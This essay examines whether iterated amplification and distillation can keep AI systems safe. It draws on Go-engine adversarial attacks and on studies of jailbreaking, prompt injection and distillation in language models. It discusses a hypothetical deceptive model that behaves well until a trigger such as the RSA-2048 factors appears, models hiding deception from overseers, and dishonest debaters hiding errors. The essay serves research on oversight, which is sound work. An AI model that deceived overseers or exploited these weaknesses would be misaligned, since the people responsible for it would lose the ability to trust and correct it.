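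But Gleave thinks the number of ratings could be enormous. It might grow linearly with the complexity of the task if the reward model generalizes correctly from each correction, but exponentially if people have to correct most mistakes one at a time.

Suppose a family of tricks varies in $k$ features, each either present or absent. In the good case, one correction per feature is enough, while in the bad case each of the $2^k$ combinations needs its own. Christiano's ten people, each making one judgement every 30 seconds, supply about 2 million a year.

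| Features | Corrections needed in the good case | In the bad case | Working time in the bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | Under an hour and a half |
| 20 | 20 | About 1 million | Six months |
| 30 | 30 | About 1 billion | Over 500 years |

KataGo seems to fall somewhere between the two. Wu describes an enormous variety of ring fights, which fits the bad case well. But the defended networks learned to resist some attacks they had never trained against, so they didn't need a separate correction for every ring. Developers and attackers have in effect been running Greenblatt's four steps on KataGo since 2022, and attackers could still find a new trick in the last published round. Gleave asks why corrections that are a by-product of human feedback should work better than adversarial training, which aims directly at robustness and hasn't achieved it.

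Greenblatt can fairly answer that KataGo is the wrong comparison, because people judge KataGo by whether any attack on it exists, whereas a reward model only needs to get the main model to behave well. This answer is strong for ordinary reward training but weaker for IDA, where the model produced in one round becomes the helper in the next and its remaining blind spots carry over.

Gleave and Greenblatt also disagreed about how being rewarded for tricks during training affects a model. Gleave worried that part of the model might learn to work against its designers, and that later corrections might teach that part to hide instead of removing it. Greenblatt expected occasional rewards of this kind to have little effect on how the model generalises. Gleave later said that either outcome was possible and that the case for concern doesn't depend on which one occurs.

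Gleave's remaining objection is the most serious one for IDA. Step 2 requires people to recognise bad answers. They usually can when judging a summary of a news article, but they may not be able to when judging a choice between two transit systems, which is the kind of question IDA is meant for. Collecting more ratings doesn't help if the raters are wrong or have no idea.

The best case Gleave sees for Greenblatt's position is that scalable oversight already has to deal with people who answer "I don't know" to many questions. A helper might learn to give the same answer whenever an input looks like an attack, and the oversight procedure could then break the question down further, as it does with other hard questions. Gleave thinks this may be much easier than full robustness, but still hard. KataGo usually detects the danger to its ring far too late, which suggests that recognizing attacks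 is not easy. In some of the games that Wang and colleagues studied, KataGo's estimate of its chances then swung wildly, while the adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident.

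## Do language models trained in similar loops show the same gap?

Developers now train many language models in a loop much like KataGo's. The model reasons about a problem at length or tries it many times, a checker selects the attempts that worked, and training makes the model, or a smaller one, more likely to answer that way. Extra reasoning often makes these models harder to attack, at least where the rules are clear, but training them to copy another model's reasoning often makes them more vulnerable, though how much varies widely.

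### A loop with a checker

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model trains on its own answers after a program checks them. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) defines the reward as 1 if the program confirms the answer and 0 otherwise. The program may be a compiler, an equation solver or a theorem prover.

Training usually compares several attempts at the same problem. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a common version in which the model makes eight attempts and training standardises each score against the group. If two of the eight are correct, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the correct ones become more likely.

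If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens 17% of the time to a model that solves the problem once in five attempts, and 99% of the time to one that solves it once in a thousand. Similarly, KataGo's loop stalled on rings because its search rated the saving move no higher than the others.

The main difference from IDA, which relies on a person's judgement, is that a program checks the result and nobody has to judge how the model reached it. This gives the loop something like the true final score of a Go game, but only for tasks that a program can check.

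The checker also doesn't test for safety. A reward for correct mathematics doesn't measure how a model handles harmful requests, so that behaviour can drift without affecting the reward, much as KataGo could misjudge rings with almost no increase in its loss.

### What the loop does to safety

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, offer a theoretical reason to expect little drift. They treat an answer as following one of several lines of reasoning $r$, each with a fixed chance $g(r)$ of being correct and a fixed chance of being safe. Training includes a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model $p_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy under this objective is

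$$p^{*}(r) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(r)\, e^{g(r)/\beta}$$

Lines of reasoning that succeed more often become more common. If success and safety are statistically independent, the average safety of the answers stays the same.

Suppose half the lines of reasoning reach a correct answer, and training triples their weight relative to the rest. Three quarters of the answers are then correct. If 90% of the lines in each group are safe, 90% of the answers remain safe. But if 85% of the correct lines and 95% of the others are safe, the share of safe answers falls from 90% to 87.5%.

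Independence seems plausible for arithmetic. But the theorem treats each prompt separately, whereas real training updates one shared network. Rewards for mathematics can therefore change the model's answers to requests that were not in its training.

Cho and colleagues also compared models before and after training on five sets of harmful requests. After training with checked answers, the share of harmful responses fell by an average of 3 percentage points. In two models trained to imitate written-out reasoning, it rose by an average of 25 points.

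Harmful responses fell slightly on average but increased in some runs. The average fell only because of two runs that started with a mathematics model, which had little safety to lose because it responded harmfully to 62.6% of the largest set of requests before training. A 32-billion-parameter model with ordinary instruction training went from 9.9% to 15.7% on the same set, while the two imitators that started from the same model reached 27.5% and 50.3%. Training with checked answers therefore did far less damage than imitation, but probably still did some.

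These were plain requests that nobody had adapted to the model. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) attacked Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, after each stage of its training. They used a low-compute attack that tries stock disguises for the request, one in which another model keeps rewriting the request, and a high-compute attack that uses the target's weights to search for a damaging string of characters.

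| Stage of training | Stock disguises | Rewriting | Search using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any safety training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation of example answers | 50% | 42% | 31% |
| Preferences between answers | 67% | 75% | 52% |
| Checked answers | 90% | 79% | 54% |

The figures are the share of harmful requests on which the attack succeeded within ten attempts. Training on checked answers made the attack that needs the fewest resources much more effective and barely changed the other two. Most of the added vulnerability to those two came from the preference stage, which has no exact checker.

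This is only one training run, and Cho and colleagues tested different models. Still, it resembles the Go results in one respect, since a program can become easier to attack while its ordinary performance holds up. It also gives a reason not to blame imitation in general, because imitating suitable examples gave Tulu 3 most of its resistance.

### More reasoning as a defence

For a language model, the counterpart of a deeper search is a longer chain of reasoning. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (January 2025) attacked OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how long the models reasoned. The researchers did not train the models against the attacks. In some tests, a model had to solve a mathematics problem while ignoring a passage that the attacker controlled and used to pursue a goal such as making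 the model answer 42 or add 1 to the correct answer. In others, the attacker planted instructions in a web page. In most of these tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero as reasoning time increased.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how long it was reasoning. They needed 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five levels of reasoning time and 22.6 at the highest. This is weaker evidence of a steady trend, because the middle three levels were almost the same, at 16.8, 15.6 and 15.9, and each level had only 20 successful prompts.

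Extra reasoning did not help when the rule was unclear. At every level of reasoning, an attacking program could reword a harmful request within a few attempts so that an answer no longer clearly broke the rules. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the grader and the models' rules. An attacker may also be able to make a model reason for less time, which removes the protection that extra reasoning provides.

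Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, repeated the test on 12 open models, limiting their reasoning to between 100 and 16,000 tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). More reasoning helped the models ignore planted instructions and keep secrets, but had little effect on whether they refused harmful requests. The benefit also depended on attackers seeing only the final answer, because longer reasoning has more chances to reveal something they want. If each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it, 100 tokens will do so about 1% of the time and 16,000 tokens about 80% of the time.

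| What the test measured | Least reasoning | Most reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions ignored (QwQ-32B) | About 35% | About 75% |
| Secrets kept (QwQ-32B) | About 60% | About 80% |
| Harmful requests refused (Qwen3-8B) | About 70% | About 70% |
| Planted instructions kept out of the reasoning itself (R1-Qwen-14B) | About 90% | Under 20% |

In the successful cases, more reasoning helped the model follow a clear instruction to ignore the attacker's text. More reasoning helps less when the model misreads its input. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) report in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that a version of o1 that reads images still misclassified 39% of images altered by an attacker at the longest reasoning time shown, compared with 46% originally.

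The researchers suggest that extra computation adds robustness mainly to models that already have some. To test this, they asked three image-reading models to describe a picture and ignore the text in it, while an attacker altered the pixels. Adding an explicit warning about the text made the attack much harder on a model with heavy adversarial training, made little difference on one with light training, and made the attack easier on one with none. Another model gained little from longer reasoning until the researchers hardened the part that processes images.

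One of the pictures shows a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The original model's reasoning mentions the snout four times, describes it as absent, and leads to a wrong answer. The hardened model's reasoning notes the snout 28 times. This is the closest match to KataGo, whose search repeatedly used the same network to evaluate the same ring, which the network misjudged.

Reasoning may also do little to change a decision the network has effectively already made. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal state of four open models at the first token of their reasoning. With refusals and compliances weighted equally, the classifier was 76% to 88% accurate at predicting whether the model would refuse. Once the first fifth of the reasoning was fixed, different continuations rarely changed whether the model refused.

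Turning reasoning on changed the usual decision for at most 30% of prompts. None of the four models improved both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. The models seem to reconsider much less than their written reasoning suggests, though an early decision can still be right, since many requests are obviously harmful or harmless.

### Smaller models that copy a larger one's reasoning

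Developers often skip most of the loop by training a smaller model to reproduce a strong model's reasoning. DeepSeek made several smaller models this way from its model R1. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the models they started from. In one test, attackers added text encouraging the model to comply. This attack succeeded against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 7.9% of the time before distillation and 58.6% of the time after.

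Two Qwen students became more resistant to the same kind of attack. One of them started from a model with no instruction training, so it probably had less safety behaviour to lose. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) also found mixed results in six pairs of models. Refusal rates fell from 26–33% before distillation to 20–28% after it. But most models also gave fewer harmful answers, and the highest rate of harmful answers fell from 17.8% to 7.6%, so a student that refuses less often is not always less safe.

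Training on harmless data can still make a model easier to attack. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026), three student models learned only from harmless instructions, yet attacks on all three succeeded more often in most tests, and nearly three times as often in the worst cases. The increase was smaller when the training prompts left out the usual chat format.

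A teacher's safe answers can still be poor training data. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that reasoning which ended in a safe response often failed to recognise the harm or wavered about whether to help. Removing every risky example would have left only 6.6% of the data. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), training students on a teacher's refusals made attacks on them more successful. When the researchers kept only simple refusals, two of the three students became safer than before distillation, but the third still became less safe. Much of the problem therefore seems to come from the choice of examples rather than from distillation itself.

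The failures also look less systematic than KataGo's. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) sampled eight answers to each harmful question from distilled students. Many questions that first got an unsafe answer got a safe one more than half the time. A vote among several answers could correct such failures, whereas more samples from KataGo's network would mostly repeat the same judgement about a ring. But the variation also helps an attacker who can keep asking. If each answer has a 40% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in eight is 98%.

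### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student could acquire a teacher's trait from data that seemed to have nothing to do with it, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves cats, for example.
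2. The teacher continues sequences of random three-digit numbers.
3. The researchers discard any output that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. A student trains on the numbers without seeing the prompt about cats.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal, and it sometimes names cats far more often than before.

If this happened in every round of a training loop, inspecting the data would not be enough to show that distillation was safe. But the effect has failed to appear under many conditions. The original experiments found it when the teacher and student were the same model, such as GPT-4.1. The study *Nature* published in 2026 used simple traits, and the mechanism behind the effect was still unclear, according to Nature Asia. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tried to pass preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between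 Qwen and OLMo models and found no transfer in either direction. A Qwen student trained on numbers from an OLMo teacher with a preference for dogs named dogs 5.2% of the time, compared with 10.1% before training.

Nief and colleagues tested how the student's training method affects the transfer. Most open-model experiments use LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. The transfer depended heavily on the size of this addition, called its rank. A Qwen student's preference for wolves started at 8.9%. It was 1.0% at rank 2, peaked at 50.4% at rank 32 and fell to 10.3% at rank 512. The transfer disappeared when they trained all the weights.

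The result also depended on the system prompt. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time had the same system prompt in training and testing. When tested without a system prompt, it named them only 12.9% of the time.

These failures don't mean the effect is rare. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found it in all eight new training tasks it tried, though not for every animal. When students learned to summarise text, a preference for whales passed on almost every time, but one for giraffes never did. Those experiments also used LoRA, so the objection that training all the weights might prevent the transfer still stands.

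Kim and Choi found that a judge model can pass a trait to a student model through scores alone. The student wrote numbers or invented syllables, and a judge that had been given a favourite animal scored them. The student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 settings. The transfer vanished when the researchers removed only the part of the score that differed between judges with different favourites.

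The effects were small. A typical shift changed the relative likelihood of two animals' names by about 7%, and the students' actual choices hardly changed. The researchers detected no transfer with judges from another model family. Still, they report that undesirable dispositions can also reach a student's answers this way. This is relevant to the worry about helper models because a flaw in the helper could reach the main model through ratings that look harmless, whereas a program that checks arithmetic has no preferences to pass on.

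Hidden transfer probably doesn't explain how Go networks inherit the blind spot for rings. Such transfer seems to need closely related models, but Tseng and colleagues trained a larger transformer from random weights on a smaller transformer's games.

### Do larger models resist attack better?

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. The compute-heavy search needed 20 times as much computation against a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters as against one with 0.5 billion. The stock disguises needed only 2.8 times as much, and within ten attempts they still worked on 94% of requests to the larger model, compared with 99% for the smaller one.

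Most of the twentyfold rise comes from running a larger model, not from a need for many more steps. Each step of that attack runs the target more than a hundred times, and the larger model takes roughly 15 times as much compute to run.

Li and colleagues found no consistent relation between size and safety across 32 open models, and in most families the larger models were more vulnerable. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of size, because developers also train these models differently.

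*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured how much more computation an attacker needs when the defender uses more for adversarial training. On a spam-detection task, when the defender doubled its computation, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling its own. This held at every model size in the study. But larger models started from a better position, so the researchers think defence might gain the advantage in the long run if the trend continues. Nobody has measured the same trend in Go, where the defended networks differed more in training than in size.

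Recent commercial models suggest that the advantage has not yet appeared. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed ways of disguising the requests almost never worked, but attacks that adapted to the model's replies still did, and newer versions were not always more robust than older ones. As with KataGo, resistance to familiar attacks was weak evidence of resistance to attacks that could adapt. A successful attack may also be more useful on a stronger model. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, report that attacks reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's benchmark performance by 33.1% on average, but the stronger Claude Opus 4.6's by only 7.7%.

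### Why none of these experiments tests IDA

The 2018 experiments on toy problems ran a version of the IDA loop but measured only accuracy. The language-model studies measure safety, but they amplify a single model by having it reason for longer or try again. No person splits up the questions or chooses what to ask next, so the studies can't show whether human direction would catch the errors that longer reasoning misses.

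Most of these studies also cover just one round. They compare a model before and after distillation, or with more and less reasoning, and the next model is seldom trained on the amplified model's answers. Losses from separate experiments can't simply be added up to predict the result of ten connected rounds. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated self-distillation over many rounds, but without a person directing a team of helpers between rounds.

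The starting models were already vulnerable to attack, as KataGo was, and many of the distilled students trained on data not selected for safety. A careful version of IDA would presumably include data selected for safety, so the worst results may overstate how much safety distillation loses.

"Safe" also means something different in these tests, which mostly count how often a model refuses harmful requests or ignores an attacker's instructions. A model that gives a user dangerous instructions on request fails a refusal test, but it may be safe in Christiano's sense, because it is doing what that user wants.

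## What could make a step-by-step safety claim hold?

The weakest premise of the induction seems to be that training a model to copy a safe system produces a safe model. Most proposed repairs are meant to support this premise. Others are meant to make a team of helpers more dependable than its members, or to keep training from exploiting the flaws that helpers still have. Only adversarial training has been seriously tested on superhuman Go programs. The Go results offer hints about the other repairs, and Go is a good place to test them.

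### Searching for failures, or proving there are none

In 2018, Christiano suggested adversarial training, verification and transparency as ways to make distillation safe on every input. They are meant to rule out only malign failures, and they work best when the overseer is much smarter than the model being trained. In IDA, the overseer would be the amplified system, so a team of copies of $X_n$ would examine $X_{n+1}$. Distillation succeeds if the new model never gives an answer that the team would judge catastrophic.

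Adversarial training can't show that no inputs producing such answers remain, however long the adversary searches. Christiano imagines a case where the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. A year of searching would then reach about the 24th failure, and a search a thousand times as long would reach only the 34th.

Go looks different, and arguably worse. The last attack in Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds took 1,005 GPU-days. If each attack had needed twice as much computation as the one before, it would have taken about 61,000. Attackers seem to have a large supply of weaknesses that each take a similar amount of computation to exploit.

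Experiments with language models have given a similar result. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Redwood Research (2022) trained a filter to block text that describes injuries, and gave human attackers a tool for finding its mistakes. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites this work as evidence that language models remain exploitable even after a lot of adversarial training. A stronger test in Go would be to train dozens of adversaries from different random starts, defend against all of them at once, and then have an outside team attack the defended engine. The defence would be working if the effort needed to find the next attack began to rise steeply.

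Verification replaces the search with a proof that no failure exists. It needs a precise definition of failure, and nobody can write one for "catastrophic". Christiano suggests using a slow but trusted model of the overseer as the definition. If researchers had such a model for the first round, they could use it to verify the next model, and so on, with proofs replacing the distillation premise. But most verification methods evaluate the definition a huge number of times, and here each evaluation would require running a whole team.

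Proofs of robustness are still far from adequate for image classifiers. According to Gleave and McLean, DensePure, a leading method in 2022, provably classified 77.8% of test images correctly when an attacker could change them by a tiny amount. The figure fell to 54.6% when the changes were three times as large, though still invisible to people. The best ordinary classifier reached 91% on unaltered images.

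Go suits verification better than most tasks because its rules define failure exactly. Researchers could solve a set of ring fights on a small board and try to prove that a network never rates a doomed ring as safe.

Transparency means looking inside the model to see how it reaches its answers. Since a malign failure must use skills that training exercised, Christiano hopes the parts of the model that cause it will be active on ordinary training data. That doesn't help with rings, where the problem is a skill KataGo never learned. Wang and colleagues did find unusual activity inside the network, but they already knew to compare boards with and without a ring.

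A fairer test would be to plant a new weakness in a Go network and ask researchers to find it without knowing what it is or playing any games. Training the network on whatever they found would carry a risk, because after many corrections the only failures left might be the ones nobody can understand.

### Attacks that nobody can construct

Some dangerous inputs are impossible to produce during training. Christiano's example is RSA-2048, a very large number whose two prime factors nobody has found. A deceptive model could behave well until it sees the factors. No adversary could show them to the model in training, but someone may publish them one day.

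Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary describe such an input without producing it. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger develops the idea, which came from Christiano, in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. The overseer estimates how the model would behave on inputs that fit a description $\alpha$, partly by examining the model's internals. Training then tries to reduce the largest value of

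$$P(\alpha)\cdot P(\text{unacceptable}\mid\alpha)$$

where $P(\alpha)$ is the chance that such an input turns up once the model is in use.

In Go, a description might be "Black has a large ring and White is surrounding it". Rings that aren't already safe occur in less than 0.1% of ordinary games, so the product in ordinary play is below 0.001 even if KataGo loses every such game. Against the cyclic adversary, the product is close to 1. The overseer therefore has to predict who will use the model as well as how the model behaves.

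Hubinger's treatment of random failures has the same limitation. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in $n$ training episodes, and that every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. The chance of at least one failure in the next $m$ episodes is then

$$\frac{m}{n+m+1}$$

After 50 million acceptable games, the chance of a failure in the next 50,000 would be 0.1%. But the formula applies only if the new games come from the same source as the old ones, and an attacker's games don't.

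*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares ways of combining such safeguards. Five of the proposals use relaxed adversarial training, and four of those add it to some form of amplification. In the simplest of the four, the model learns both to imitate the amplified system and to lower the probability of catastrophe that the amplified system assigns to the model.

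In another proposal, the amplified system inspects the model only at intervals, so the model may already have become deceptive and begun hiding it by the time of an inspection. Constant pressure from the overseer during training might prevent deception from developing, but Hubinger warns that the model may then learn to satisfy the overseer without being safe. The Go results seem to support this warning, since the defended networks learned to handle the rings they trained on but still misjudged similar ones.

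A Go version could use search as the overseer. A large enough search finds the winning move in most of the ring positions that KataGo misplays with a smaller search. An adversary would propose descriptions of positions, the large search would evaluate the network's moves in them, and the network would train to reduce its blunders. Hubinger counts honest mistakes as acceptable, so the experimenters would need a stricter rule, such as never losing a large group that the overseer could have saved. After this training, they would train a new adversary to test whether the network had become robust or had only learned to avoid the blunders the overseer could detect.

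### Voting and splitting up the input

Reliability amplification combines several copies of a model that usually behaves well into a system that fails less often. In Christiano's version, three copies discuss a decision and each proposes an action. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the system picks at random among those with the most votes. If each copy fails independently with probability $\varepsilon$, and one bad copy can't mislead two good ones, the system fails with probability

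$$3\varepsilon^2 - 2\varepsilon^3$$

This would support the amplification premise only if the copies start out reliable enough. Suppose an amplified answer needs ten good subanswers, three independent teams each produce an amplified answer and vote, and distillation copies the result perfectly.

| Round | Independent errors, starting at 1% | Independent errors, starting at 0.1% | A flaw every copy shares, on 0.1% of questions |
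|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 0.03% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 13% | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 86% | 0.00002% | 0.1% |

Voting removes errors faster than amplification adds them only below a threshold of about 0.35%, above which errors accumulate. Voting leaves the shared flaw unchanged, because the copies that get the affected questions wrong vote for the same wrong answers.

Voting has other limits. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and copies with different good answers can't recognise each other's as good, the bad answer still wins 1% of the time. Voting on long plans is even harder. Three sensible plans for a transit system may be incompatible, so taking the first step of one commits the team to a single copy's plan.

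Several Go programs could vote on each move. The existing cyclic adversary would probably lose to such a committee, since it rarely beats Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. But both programs also misjudge rings of stones, so a useful test would need an adversary trained against the committee itself.

Security amplification addresses the shared flaws by trying to make bad inputs harder to find. Christiano's main idea is that no copy sees the whole input. Suppose every copy fails when it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". A different copy would look at each word and answer questions about it, and other copies would use the answers to work out what the phrase means. An attacker would have to manipulate the copies into writing the phrase to each other, and the copies could make that difficult by varying their wording at random.

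Christiano later concluded that this procedure can't work on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible. Repeated rounds of it would also leave the vulnerabilities that the learning process adds, removing only those that came from the human. KataGo inherited no vulnerabilities from a human, so its blind spot for rings comes entirely from the learning process, and security amplification would not remove it.

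Researchers could test both amplification and distillation with a Go player that splits up the counting of liberties, as a team of helpers could. This amplified player should count the liberties of ring-shaped groups correctly. Researchers would then distil it into a single network and check whether the network still counts them correctly, including for rings of sizes and shapes missing from its training.

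### Training against many opponents

Another option is to replace self-play with methods designed to make a player hard to exploit. These would support the distillation premise by ensuring that the training data includes the situations in which the player does worst.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keep a growing population of strategies:

1. Play the strategies in the population against each other.
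2. Find the mixture of them that is hardest for the others to beat.
3. Train a new strategy to beat that mixture, and add it to the population.

In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock adds paper. The best mixture of the two is paper alone, so the population adds scissors next. Once it has all three, the best mixture is to play each a third of the time, which can't be exploited.

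In Go, each new strategy is a trained adversary, and the attacks in Tseng and colleagues' experiment took an average of about 570 GPU-days to train. At that rate, a population of 100 would take more than twice the computation used to train Latest, and Wu's description of the variety of ring fights suggests that 100 might not be nearly enough. Training would take less computation if new adversaries could start from old ones, as several of the successful attacks did.

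DeepMind's DeepNash uses a different method to seek an unexploitable strategy. It plays against itself, but a penalty for moving away from a reference strategy keeps training from cycling through strategies. Once play settles, the current strategy becomes the new reference and the process repeats. DeepNash reached the level of human experts at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. AlphaStar, which trained against a population of opponents, did the same in the video game StarCraft. Like KataGo's ratings, these results measure average-case performance. When Gleave and McLean wrote in 2023, neither system had an open-source replication for outsiders to attack.

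PATROL, a defence that Guo and colleagues presented in 2023, also looks for an equilibrium in two-player games. It comes with a proven lower bound on how well the trained player does against any adversarial policy. The Go experiments lack this kind of evidence, since attacks give only lower bounds on exploitability. A guarantee of winning at least 45% of games would cap exploitability at 0.1. It is unclear whether a useful guarantee is possible for a game as large as Go.

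Researchers could first compare training methods on a small game. Hex on a four-by-four board has at most 43 million arrangements of stones, so a computer can work out the best possible opponent for each player exactly. Researchers could train players by self-play, PSRO and a method like DeepNash's, with the same amount of computation for each, and measure exploitability after every round. If the alternatives to self-play produce clearly less exploitable players, the next tests would be on larger boards and then Go.

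### Can a decomposed answer resist a dishonest helper?

So far the helpers have been honest, if sometimes wrong. In debate, a relative of IDA, one AI defends an answer by splitting it into subclaims, another attacks it, and a person judges only the last and smallest subclaim. Beth Barnes and others tried this with human debaters and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They thought this serious problem might be an important limitation for IDA as well.

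*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Alice claims that a huge number is prime. Bob can run a quick test that shows it isn't, but nobody can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into, say, ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but Bob can't tell which.

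In prover-estimator debate, Bob instead gives each claim a probability of being true, here 90%. Alice picks one claim and says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low. The further off it is in that direction, the more she earns. Alice can't find the factor either, so the claim she picks is probably true and Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she repeats the trick within that range, his error drops to about one point. An argument whose flaw nobody can find therefore earns Alice very little.

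This would support the amplification premise, because it gives conditions under which a decomposed answer deserves trust even if a participant wants to deceive. They are demanding conditions:

- There is at least one way to split the problem in which an honest Alice can answer every subquestion.
- That way of splitting is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims can't change the conclusion much.
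- Each split has only a few parts. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which exceeds a billion when $q$ is 10.
- The person judges the smallest claims correctly.
- Training reaches the equilibrium that the theorem describes.

Alice then answers all but a small fraction of typical questions correctly. If only the stability condition fails, the protocol errs on the side of caution, since an honest Bob can still defeat a false argument but an honest Alice may be unable to win with a true one. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that broke the main theorem, and the July 2026 version corrects the definition.

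That is still an average-case guarantee. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee that holds for every question. In its protocol, Alice says which subclaims are true, and Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks a subclaim at random to examine further.

Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones that Alice wrongly counts as support. A random paper from her two thirds is then one of these with probability

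$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

If Alice instead relies on 50 papers out of 99, one wrong paper overturns the result, and Bob's chance of picking it is 1 in 50. The sensitivity $\rho$ is 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. With $d$ levels of splitting, one debate catches a false answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$.

| | Two thirds of the papers ($\rho = 4$) | 50 papers of 99 ($\rho = 50$) |
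|---|---|---|
| Chance of catching a false answer, one level | 1 in 4 | 1 in 50 |
| Chance with three levels | 1 in 64 | 1 in 125,000 |
| Debates needed for a 99% chance, three levels | 293 | About 576,000 |

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on such problems if it can use human judgement only by asking questions.

Ring fights don't meet this condition. A ring is safe only if every White attack fails, so one successful attack refutes the claim that it is safe. If White has 200 possible moves, the sensitivity is 200. An attack of three White moves then gives Bob a guaranteed chance of only about 1 in $200^3$, or 1 in 8 million. The protocol would err on the side of caution and not accept the ring as safe, but it would do the same if the ring really was safe.

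The theorems also assume that the judge's answers are true, so any blind spot in the judge, whether a person or a model trained to imitate one, carries over into the result. A winning honest strategy may also be hard to learn, a point central to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026). In many of the ring positions KataGo lost, it had winning moves available but didn't find them. Early attempts to train language models on prover-estimator debate have run into this kind of gap between what the theory guarantees and what training produces.

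In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes wrote that she was impressed by the technical work but not convinced that it should change many minds about hidden errors in decomposed arguments. The UK AI Security Institute's plan, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), still lists a solution to that problem among debate's requirements, along with good human input and guarantees that training explores enough. Even if those requirements are met, the plan claims enough safety only for settings where a few mistakes do little harm.

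One could test the protocol in Go by having two copies of KataGo debate whether a group will live. The rules of Go would settle the debate once a line reaches a capture. The interesting comparison is between rings and ordinary fights of the same length. The protocol can't help if Bob rates a ring as 99% safe when it is in danger, because it relies on Bob's estimates being less confident where they may be wrong.

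### Taking pressure off the helpers

Gleave and McLean are more hopeful about designs that tolerate flawed helpers than about making the helpers robust. They compare this to computer security, where a program with few privileges can do little damage even if someone breaks into it. Such designs are meant to ensure that cases where the premises of the induction are false rarely come up in training, though they don't make the premises true.

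Imitation is the simplest option because it gives a model little incentive to exploit the helper, but alone it limits the model to the level of whoever it copies. A compromise is to sample several answers from an imitator, keep the one the helper rates highest, and stop there. Gleave and McLean suggest distilling this selection into the model to reduce computation.

One such round is mild, but the effect compounds over repeated rounds. If distillation is perfect, choosing the best of 100 answers from a model that already gives best-of-100 answers is the same as choosing the best of 10,000 from the original model. If one original answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the helper, as in the earlier calculation, the model exploits it in 1% of its answers after one round, 63% after two and practically all of them after three. A limit on optimisation in an amplify-and-distill loop therefore has to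 cover the whole run.

Developers can undo the damage by resetting the main model. They train it for a while, collect human ratings of its new answers and correct the helper. They then return it to its earlier checkpoint and repeat the training with the corrected helper, moving on only once people approve of the results. This can work even if the helper is fooled, as long as the same trick doesn't keep fooling it. Gleave expects this to need many more ratings than ordinary training, and suggests using the number of extra ratings to measure the burden of a lack of robustness.

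Old checkpoints can also show where a problem began. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger proposes a binary search, which tests the middle checkpoint, discards the half that can't contain the change and repeats, taking about ten tests for 1,000 checkpoints. This works only if the overseer can recognise the problem. For rings, it would point to a very early stage, since both networks that Tseng and colleagues followed through training became vulnerable early on.

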